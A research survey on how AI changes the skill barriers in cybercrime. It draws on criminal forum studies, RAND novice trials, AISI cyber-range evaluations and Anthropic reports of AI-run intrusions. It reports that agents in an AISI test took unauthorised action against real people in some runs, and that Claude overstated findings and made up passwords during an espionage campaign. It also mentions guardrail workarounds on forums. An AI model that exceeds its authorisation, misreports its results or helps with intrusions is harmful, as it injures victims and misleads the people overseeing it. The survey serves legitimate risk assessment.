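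Adding up costs makes sense if an attacker can complete any stage by spending enough on it. This fairly describes a well-funded organisation deciding where to put its staff, but not a novice, who may be unable to complete a stage at all in the time a Google expert would need. Some stages are also quick but easy to get wrong. Choosing what to steal might take an afternoon, and a bad choice can make the rest of the work worthless. The survey therefore shows where skilled labour goes, which may not be where the binding constraint is.

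Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 cybersecurity challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones, and they concluded that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale. Those scores are now outdated. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. The cost estimates are less outdated because they describe the work without AI.

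### Adding up warning signs

Guru and colleagues' own method scores the risk posed by people who misuse Anthropic's models, and they applied it to the 832 banned accounts. The score has three parts:

Risk = Threat (0–35) + Vulnerability (0–35) + Impact (0–30)

Threat covers the person's intent, technical sophistication and efforts to escape detection, along with outside intelligence about the person. Vulnerability covers how far the AI can enable the harm and how the person gets access to the AI. Tools that can automate actions score higher. Impact covers the actual or potential consequences.

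Cyber risk formulas traditionally multiply these three factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because multiplying would hide partial signals. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user produces a working offensive tool by accident. Multiplication would give zero because the user has no harmful intent, even though the AI has helped create something dangerous. In the other example, someone with clear intent has built malicious software, but investigators know of no victim. Multiplication would again give zero, just when early detection would be most useful.

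Multiplying the scores instead of adding them can reverse a ranking. An account that scores 35 for threat, 35 for vulnerability and 0 for impact totals 70, while one that scores 20 on all three totals 60. Dividing each score by its maximum and multiplying the results gives the first account 0 and the second about 22 percent.

Addition treats the factors as substitutes, which would be a mistake in a model of whether an attack succeeds. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not predict success. Addition suits an investigator who sees only part of an operation, because a zero may mean only that the evidence has not turned up yet. A multiplied score could avoid treating missing evidence as a zero, but someone would have to supply a best guess for each unknown factor. The added score measures how concerning a case is, so a person can score highly while lacking a skill that the attack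 requires.

### From one attack to a year of harm

In a report from the research group SaferAI, Murray and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplication, much as Anterola and colleagues do, but they split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year. Doubling either number raises expected harm as much as doubling the chance that each attempt succeeds.

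Murray and colleagues built nine such models of cyberattacks. To estimate AI's effect, they asked how each factor would change as AI improved on two benchmarks. Nine human experts gave estimates for one model, and language models playing the part of experts gave them for the others. In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 increased total risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

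A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that experts would estimate the final harm better if asked about it directly, particularly when they know more about an AI model than its benchmark scores. That may be true, but a single estimate of the total harm doesn't show which factor or stage is holding attackers back.

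## Did cheaper tools remove the skill barrier for cybercriminals?

Years before AI could write code, cheaper tools had removed the skill barrier for people who only wanted to launch a simple attack. The barrier remained for people who ran the services behind those attacks or tried to earn a living from crime. Cybercrime therefore provides early evidence of what becomes scarce when technical work becomes cheap.

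### Attacks for hire

In the 1980s and early 1990s, most computer break-ins were the work of a few fairly skilled people who built their own tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how programmers then began to sell their tools, but many buyers could not get them to work and paid for help. In its account, sellers then found they could earn more by running the tools themselves and selling access, an arrangement criminologists call cybercrime as a service.

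From 2007, sellers of Zeus, a program that steals banking details, charged several thousand dollars a copy, and each buyer had to adapt it to particular banks. Then someone leaked the source code, and nobody needed to buy it any more. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in the same community began charging a monthly fee to set up and maintain Zeus for others. They could no longer make money from the program itself, so they charged for the next task that customers could not do.

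Booters require even less skill from the customer. A booter is a website that charges a fee to flood a target with traffic until the target goes offline. Many customers are video game players who want to disconnect an opponent. Services like this can reduce the skill barrier "to near zero", according to *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

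### The work behind the services

Collier and colleagues studied how the people who run booter services spend their time. They held eleven interviews with people in the business and searched an archive of posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Most of the work was dull. Operators rented and repaired servers, answered customers who did not understand the service, dealt with failed payments and enforced rules about whom customers could attack.

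Only some of the people who do this dull work are hard to replace. Forum moderators read huge numbers of posts for about $20 a month or for nothing, and one administrator admitted that a new owner would just pick new staff. Competent server managers are much harder to find. They keep the machines running, deal with hosting companies that ban them, and move the service after a shutdown. A booter that loses its server manager can quickly lose its reputation and then its customers.

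Boredom makes the shortage worse. The work brings little respect from other hackers and little chance of promotion, and many people burn out. One booter operator lost all motivation after almost a year and left. These businesses are partly short of people willing to keep doing a tedious job, and that willingness isn't usually counted as a hacking skill.

Buyers also had to find an honest seller in markets full of fraud, get the product to work, and cash out whatever they stole. Forums reduce the risk of fraud with reputation systems and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods.

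A few competent managers can support many services and very many customers. One booter operator said 70 percent of the site's attack capacity came from other sites. The managers' skill therefore limits how much the market can offer but doesn't limit any one customer until the service fails.

Collier and colleagues also explain why operators had not automated more of this work. They could often buy the technology but lacked the skill to fit it into their daily routine. AI that handled servers and customers could therefore ease a skill shortage that better attack tools would not. The interviews concern booters, however, so they are a weaker guide to ransomware gangs and weaker still to spies.

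### Getting paid

Spam is the best-measured case of a criminal business in which arranging payment was harder than setting up the technology. In 2010, most spammers advertised for online shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software, and typically earned a commission of 30 to 50 percent. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced this business from the email to the delivery of the goods. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and made more than 100 purchases to learn which banks received the money.

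They obtained transaction details for 76 purchases, which involved only 13 banks. Three banks handled payment for over 95 percent of the goods that the spam advertised. (This figure assumes that all sites in the same sales programme used the same bank, which the purchases almost always confirmed.)

Payment was the bottleneck partly because banks were hard to replace. Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single company having registered almost 40 percent of the advertised names, but spammers could buy a new name for under a dollar and easily switch to another registrar. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such business. Levchenko and colleagues kept making purchases for another four months. Many of the sales programmes changed banks in that time, but the researchers found only one bank they had not already seen.

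In slides about the research, Savage (2013), a member of the team, defines a bottleneck as a resource that has a large effect on profit and is costly for the adversary to replace. This definition suits someone who wants to stop spam, but a bottleneck in this sense need not be a binding constraint. Suppose payment works for 95 percent of orders. Losing the bank would end all income, while fixing every failed payment would raise income by only about 5 percent. The business was easiest to disrupt at its three banks, but spammers might still have gained more from better advertising than from better banking.

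The finding also concerns card payments from willing customers. A criminal who takes cryptocurrency does not need a merchant bank, but still has to turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend without attracting the police.

### What forum users do with AI

If AI had removed the rest of the skill barrier, newcomers would probably report successes on the forums where cybercriminals trade and learn. Hughes and colleagues looked for such reports in CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts. They searched for words such as "AI", "prompt" and "model" and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. They used a topic model to group the threads by subject. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 of the threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

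Most of the 97,895 threads were not about AI-assisted crime. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to find those about coding or hacking with AI, and it classed 97.3 percent of all the threads as "other". About a fifth of the threads it did pick were irrelevant. The main findings therefore rest on the researchers' reading of the threads rather than on a count of successes and failures.

The researchers found little sign that AI was turning novices into capable attackers. Newcomers were keen on chatbots advertised as free of safety restrictions, but the researchers found no significant evidence that these helped anyone learn hacking or build a working tool. The apparent developers of one such product conceded that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. The forums are also full of ready-made scripts that already work, so AI could offer novices little extra help.

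People who could already program got more out of AI, which they used for ordinary software tasks instead of searching the web for error messages or copying code from help sites. Several users wrote that a person without some knowledge of programming cannot tell which part of the code is broken or ask the AI for the right fix. The barrier Hughes and colleagues saw in practical projects was knowing enough to find and correct mistakes systematically, which is a form of verification. AI also increased the need for verification, since checking and editing code used up some of the time users had saved on writing it.

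The benefit to skilled users was also modest. The peer-reviewed version of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* specifies that criminals were not widely using AI as a "skill multiplier" for coding specific to cybercrime. The gains were in generic programming, and the evidence for them is self-reported. People judge their own productivity badly. Hughes and colleagues cite a study of early-2025 AI tools in which software developers expected to work faster but took 19 percent longer.

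AI had more effect on schemes that earn a little money many times over, such as filling websites with text to attract advertising, running social media bots, and some romance scams. These schemes depended on automation long before ChatGPT. People still did much of the work by hand, and as more of them used AI, each page or message earned less. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots, which offered the same companionship.

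Use of AI for coding took off on the forums in early 2026, as it did in ordinary software companies. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. Newcomers still complained that they could not produce anything useful without expertise. Other users announced that they had finished a project with AI's help and then complained that they could not make money from it, so their obstacle was now running a business rather than building the software.

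Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two possible futures. They call the first the Stand-Alone Complex, after a science fiction series. In the first, AI agents do most of the jobs in a criminal gang, and sellers offer these agents as a "gang in a box" that one person can run. People still do some of the work, and rival operators fight over customers, servers and infected computers.

The second future is vibercrime, named after "vibe coding", which means asking AI for a program in everyday language and paying little attention to the code. AI would help people write software, but criminal businesses would keep their present form. Skilled programmers could maintain more projects, while beginners would set up a glut of poor services they don't understand. People would still handle most of the orchestration, trust and cash-out, much of which a gang in a box would automate.

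The forums showed mild versions of both. Coding assistants had become normal, and people who already ran large numbers of bots and websites were automating more. Forum users almost never discussed having agents handle the logistics of crime before 2026, and the discussions that appeared that year were mostly about tedious administration and running bots. Collier and colleagues had found a shortage of people willing to do administration, so progress there could matter more than further improvements in coding. Hughes and colleagues conclude that coding "was not a rate limiting step for scale and success" in these businesses.

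### Where fraudsters talk about AI

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, examined which stages of a fraud economy AI has reached. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymous Tor network. The posts and comments date from February 2018 to January 2026 and come from 50,761 accounts. They assigned each community to one of six stages and searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

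| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
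| Extraction | Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

About 97 percent of the mentions are in the first three stages, where people build up tools, data and methods. The paper's text gives 86 percent, but its own counts add up to the higher figure. Execution and extraction together have eight mentions. The first mentions of AI in these stages also came late, in May 2024 for execution and February 2025 for extraction.

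Much of this contrast comes from the hacking community, which accounts for 62 percent of all AI mentions. In the other eight communities, data acquisition and technique account for 91 percent of AI mentions, but also for 89 percent of everything people wrote. Document forgers mention AI about as often as people discussing fraud methods. If execution and extraction matched the average rate outside the hacking community, they would have about 24 mentions instead of eight. AI does seem rarer in these two stages, but the evidence is a difference of 16 posts and comments over eight years.

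Sundriyal and colleagues also counted how many stages each user took part in. Most users (71.6 percent) posted in only one. The 8.8 percent who were active in three or more stages, whom Sundriyal and colleagues call "bridgers", wrote 48.4 percent of all the content. A core of 89 accounts took part in all three later stages and at least one earlier one, and wrote 6.8 percent of the content. Sundriyal and colleagues argue that bridgers hold the fraud economy together. If they are right, few people connect the stages, which is what we would expect if orchestration were scarce.

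The counts are weak evidence for this. A user must post at least three times to appear in three stages, and at least half of the other users posted no more than twice, so heavy posters were bound to make up a large part of the bridgers. A third of the bridgers took part only in the first three stages, and someone who chats about hacking, stolen cards and fraud methods may never have combined them in a real crime.

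The claim that the later stages belong to separate groups of specialists has a similar problem. Sundriyal and colleagues base it on finding fewer shared users than expected by chance, but their estimate of chance appears to ignore the size of the communities. The estimate is about 890 shared users for execution and extraction, and almost exactly the same for hacking and extraction, although the hacking community has seven times as many authors as the execution community. If users had joined execution and extraction independently, about 140 would have posted in both, but 259 did.

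Posts about extraction, the cash-out stage, received a median of four comments, compared with two or three at the other stages. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that this could be because every laundering problem needs its own solution, because mistakes can lose the money or expose the criminal, or because people in a small community tend to answer one another. Either of the first two explanations would mean that people need a lot of help with cashing out. They expect serious operational use of AI, if it comes, to appear at this stage first.

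### How far forum talk reflects use

Discussion of AI doesn't reliably show how much people use it, since they can use it without talking about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a method that worked would have led to guides, tools and services for sale, as earlier innovations did. They found few of these for AI-assisted hacking. They also cite a smaller study of 160 forum threads by Dupont and colleagues, which likewise found little successful adoption of AI products made for crime.

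The market may also be missing because the AI companies' own agents left little demand for specialized tools. When users asked for bots that behave more like humans, others told them to use those agents, which could already do much of the job. Hughes and colleagues interpret falling discussion of AI-written articles as a sign that people had learned to produce them well. The lack of discussion about AI coding could mean the same, although steady complaints from newcomers make this less likely for novices.

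The forums also attract some kinds of cybercriminals more than others. Anyone can join them, but serious criminal groups may talk only in private, and some communities have moved to chat services such as Telegram and Discord. Newcomers who get everything they need from a chatbot have little reason to join a forum, so the novices who gained most from AI could be missing from the data. Controlled trials avoid this problem by choosing their participants. AI companies can see how people use their models, and they have reported more ambitious attacks than the forums suggest.

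The Dread data end in January 2026, just as the use of AI for coding took off on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. When they extended their study to July, they found wider use but the same need for expertise, so the conclusion about novices held through at least six more months of progress in AI.

### What law enforcement could do

The researchers recommend different targets because they find different inputs scarce. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US credit card issuers refuse certain payments to the few banks serving spammers. With a handful of test purchases, investigators could update the list of these banks faster than spammers could find new ones.

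Collier and colleagues suggest making the work of running criminal services even more boring. Closing a website can help even if it reappears elsewhere, because someone has to rebuild it each time, and a few resignations among server managers can destabilise many services. They expect less from arresting leaders, because competitors and deputies soon replace them. They also advise police to describe cybercrime as tedious and badly paid, since warnings about brilliant hackers may make it more attractive.

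Sundriyal and colleagues would focus on the bridgers, especially the 89 accounts active across the later stages, and watch the hacking and technique communities for early warning. They estimate that this would give 18 to 27 months of warning, the time from ChatGPT's release to the first mention of AI in execution and extraction. Those figures are based on only two posts or comments, so police could not safely plan around them. Removing the most prolific writers would reduce discussion, but the data cannot show how much fraud it would prevent.

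Hughes and colleagues put more weight on the guardrails meant to stop AI companies' models from helping with crime. Forum users complained that ways around them often stopped working within days or a week. A determined criminal can still get through, but the added effort makes it harder to build a large business on a restricted model. In a University of Edinburgh statement from May 2026, Collier said the more immediate danger was that companies and individuals are adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. That would lower the skill barrier even if the attackers' own tools did not improve.

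AI could also increase the number of skilled criminals by putting programmers out of work. From mid-2025, forum users worried increasingly about losing legitimate software jobs. Hughes and colleagues warn that layoffs could push experienced developers into fraud and cybercrime. Judging by the forums, these developers get the most out of AI.

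## How far does AI carry an unskilled person in controlled cyber tests?

Unlike forum posts, controlled tests can show how often novices succeed. RAND published two such tests in 2026, using the same challenges. Almost everyone with a chatbot failed the harder challenges, but AI agents later solved every challenge in under an hour.

### People with chatbots

Aguirre and colleagues ran RAND's first test, the randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. Each of the three challenges was a chain of questions that followed an attack from start to finish. Participants with AI used chatbots running leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

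Novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish the easiest challenge than novices without it. The gain was 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder challenges, with or without AI. Few of the gains were statistically significant, so chance could have produced most of them.

A trial of this size cannot measure an 18-point gain precisely. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and 20 percent of those without it finished. The margin of error would be almost 20 points in either direction, so the true gain could be zero or twice as big. The difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that AI helped novices more than technical participants.

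Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task. This could explain why the harder challenges showed so little gain. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of passing the first question from 50 to 90 percent and does nothing for the four that follow. If the novice has an 80 percent chance of passing each later question, the chance of finishing rises from about 20 to 37 percent. If that chance is only 20 percent, the chance of finishing stays below 0.2 percent, and the early help makes no visible difference because the binding constraint is in the later questions.

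Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not significant either. The figures also leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the finishers with AI were less able on average than those without it, and the true gain in speed was larger.

Because of safety restrictions, the model refused a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured help from a restricted chatbot, which may be less than the same model could give without those restrictions.

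### Agents on the same challenges

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models publicly available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours for the harder ones. The whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts were simple and contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process froze.

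Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks, but they did not test this on novices. They operated the agent themselves, and they may have noticed a frozen process sooner than someone who had never seen an attack work. One model also built on progress a different model had already made on the same system. Neither problem is likely to explain such a large change in the results.

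The retest used newer models and also had them carry out the steps themselves. Giving novices the newer models as chatbots would help separate the effects of these two changes. If the novices still failed, the advantage would come mainly from letting the AI act, whereas success would mean that better advice was enough.

### What was left for the person to do

The table compares the work that each arrangement left to the person.

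| | With a chatbot in 2025 | With an agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking well | Turn the problem into good questions and rephrase them after a refusal | State the goal in plain language |
| Understanding | Follow the answers well enough to choose the next step | Almost none needed |
| Carrying out | Perform every step and report the results back | Install the agent and start it |
| Persisting | Keep going through hours of failed attempts | Restart a frozen process |

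Until shortly before the retest, experts expected that people would have to step in more often to help AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that these systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. TechInformed reports that researchers had seen agents lose track of their progress and fail to recover from simple errors.

Human skill almost stopped being a constraint in RAND's challenges. When an agent succeeds after a plain request, more knowledge, better questions or more patience can add almost nothing to the chance of success. Installing the agent is still a hurdle for some people, but it takes ordinary computer skills, people need to learn it only once, and a chatbot can help.

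Verification also stopped being a problem, partly because of how the test works. Newcomers on the crime forums complained that they could not tell which part of an AI's code was broken, but in a capture-the-flag challenge, the flag shows whether the attack worked. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that extra computing power helps agents most where they can check their own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. RAND's challenges gave the agents unusually clear feedback, so the result may not apply to decisions with no obvious right answer, such as which of a company's files are worth stealing.

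Skill still made a large difference in a three-day hacking contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, but the figure for elite teams was up to 4.1, and less skilled teams had weaker results. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the teams with agents may have differed from the others in other ways. Its 36 challenges also gave strong teams plenty of room to do more in the same time. Agents could well let novices complete an attack they could not otherwise have managed, while also letting experts complete many more.

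### Longer simulated attacks

AISI tests agents on longer attacks with no human participant. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to take over step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table shows how agents have done on this range and two others during 2026.

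| Results published | Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

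The April result, from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, was the first time any model had finished The Last Ones. The rise from three completions to six in May could be luck, since each result came from only ten runs. A small improvement could also explain it. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising the success rate on each step from about 96.3 percent to about 98.4 percent would raise the expected completions from three in ten to six. The average number of steps completed is a steadier guide. It was 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview, and by July the best American models averaged 28.5.

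To complete a range, an agent has to perform each step, link many steps together and keep to a plan. An agent that finishes has therefore shown that it can both carry out the steps and do some orchestration, at least for the technical part of an operation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that when an agent gets stuck, its progress doesn't show which of these abilities it lacked.

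Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate on this set-up were below about 78 percent.

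AISI also tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These estimates come from separate, narrower tasks with a low limit on computing power. When AISI raised the limit twentyfold, the best models could complete 14-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, up from about 2-hour tasks.

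Computing power can be a binding constraint even when no human skill is. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens are fairly cheap, though. A run of 100 million cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, while 20 hours of an expert's time would cost about $4,800 at the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used in their cost survey.

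AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of the OpenAI models it tested on Zero Energy, so a member of the public would not get the same results from them. Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests. If the same gap held for Zero Energy, open-weight models would solve it by mid-2027, although AISI warns that they may not match the most recent jumps in ability so quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was about to become one of the leading open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The refusals that slowed RAND's participants may therefore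 delay novices more than they stop them.

### What the tests leave out

RAND's challenges and AISI's ranges have no defenders trying to stop the attack, and The Last Ones doesn't penalize an agent for setting off security alerts. In a long attack, even a mediocre defender could make a big difference. If an agent performed all 32 steps perfectly, but a defender had a 5 percent chance of noticing and ending the attack at each step, the agent would finish only about 19 percent of the time.

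Defenders would also make it harder to try again. A model that finishes one run in ten, as Kimi K3 did, has about a 65 percent chance of finishing at least once in ten runs. If half of its failures led a defender to shut it out for good, its chance of ever finishing would be about 18 percent, however many times the attacker tried. Someone who knew when to stop or wait might then help the agent, or the agent might learn to judge this itself. Tests without defenders can't show which. Sperisen and colleagues point out that such tests also leave out the help AI gives defenders.

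The difference matters less for unmonitored targets. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, all using familiar weaknesses (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

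The researchers also make several decisions that a real attacker would have to make. They choose the target, and in AISI's ranges they start the agent inside the network. RAND's participants knew that their challenges had a solution. A real attacker has to pick a company that is worth the trouble, and when an attack fails, they may not know whether the agent was too weak or the company was too secure. They would then need judgement to decide whether to keep paying for attempts.

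RAND's trial also left out the risk of arrest that real attackers face. An agent can increase that risk by doing things the attacker never asked for. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. A human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt. A novice who left an agent to work alone could attract attention through similar actions without understanding what the agent had done.

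Flags and simulated networks are also worthless outside the test, so even a perfect score says nothing about cash-out.

### Testing people as well as agents

Aguirre and colleagues advise concentrating on bottleneck tasks, but doing so now requires different challenges because agents can solve every one in the original set. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests would cost much more, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

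Aguirre and colleagues also want studies of people working with AI to become a standard part of cyber evaluations. Researchers could combine these recommendations by giving the same agent to novices and experts, letting both groups choose among several defended networks, and recording where each attempt fails. If the experts did no better, their technical knowledge would no longer be a binding constraint. Otherwise, the stages where the novices fell behind would help show which skill they lacked.

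## What do people still do in real intrusions run by AI?

In real intrusions, attackers face defenders, choose their victims and must find a use for what they steal. RAND and AISI left all of this out of their tests. The most detailed public accounts come from Anthropic, which can see the requests that attackers send to its models. In the cases it published between November 2025 and September 2026, AI did much of the technical work, while people mainly chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to use them.

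### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The group had built a system that linked the stages of an attack and ran several copies of Claude Code at once. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work in the intrusions.

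People picked the targets, approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take and keep. According to Anthropic's announcement of the case, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

People spent only minutes on each decision. In one example, the AI spent 1 to 4 hours breaking in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the AI spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could supervise roughly 20 to 30 such operations at once.

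This division of labour doesn't show which human skill mattered most. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so its estimate may leave out time that people spent building the system, choosing victims or reading stolen files. Anthropic also gives no figure for how often the operators rejected the AI's recommendations. Their judgement may have decided the outcome if they did so often, but if they almost never did, the approvals were a formality and better operators would have changed little.

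The operators had to check the AI's claims. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Suppose an attacker can get into 4 of 30 targets, and the AI reports success on those 4 and on a fifth of the other 26. More than half of its roughly nine reported successes will be false. An operator who can't tell which are real will waste much of the time the AI saved.

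Many security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes several who complained that the company had published no technical traces that others could use to confirm the attack or look for it in their own networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

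Other experts found the attack plausible but questioned how much the AI had done alone. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described a hybrid in which AI coordinated the steps under human direction and people corrected its mistakes. Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia University and NYU, considered the attacks themselves trivial and was more worried that the AI had largely run the orchestration. Both descriptions are close to Anthropic's own list of what people did. The disagreement is over how much human work lay behind the few decisions on that list, and outsiders had no way to measure it.

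### What 832 banned accounts show

One campaign is weak evidence about ordinary attackers. Guru and colleagues' study covers 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

Better detection may explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. It would explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones, which would be a large but possible change over six months.

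Even so, few of these users ran anything like the espionage campaign. About 69 percent used AI to develop tools or other capabilities for an attack, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between systems inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

A user's technical skill correlated weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The score does not measure whether attacks succeed, so this is weaker evidence against the importance of skill than it may seem.

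The choice of accounts could also have weakened the correlation. Guru and colleagues could study only accounts that Anthropic had noticed and knew enough about. Suppose Anthropic notices unskilled users mainly when they do something alarming, but skilled users even when they don't. The unskilled users in the sample would then look more dangerous than unskilled users in general, and skill would seem to matter less than it does.

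Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates the most dangerous users from the others. Their data cannot test this directly. They sorted 13,873 observed actions using a standard catalogue of attack techniques that has no entry for orchestration, so they could not count how many users did it.

Their main evidence is the 2025 espionage campaign. It received the maximum score of 100, although the group used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, so something other than the number of techniques must have set it apart. Orchestration is a plausible explanation, but the group's ample resources and choice of important targets may also have contributed.

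### A state case and a criminal case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and asserts that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In these cases, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. How they did this depended on their goals.

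One case involves a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The other involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The table compares what people did in the two cases.

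| | Russian espionage group | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Made each targeting decision, often with Ukraine or drone technology in mind | Mostly went wherever they found a way in |
| Directing the AI | Revised its standing instructions when they needed improvement | Gave it general goals, often without understanding the victim's systems |
| Using the results | Gathered intelligence | Demanded ransoms and sold data and access |

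Knowing which ministry or manufacturer to target mattered a lot to the espionage group, because only certain organisations had the information it wanted. AI had already taken over much of the work of maintaining the group's software and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

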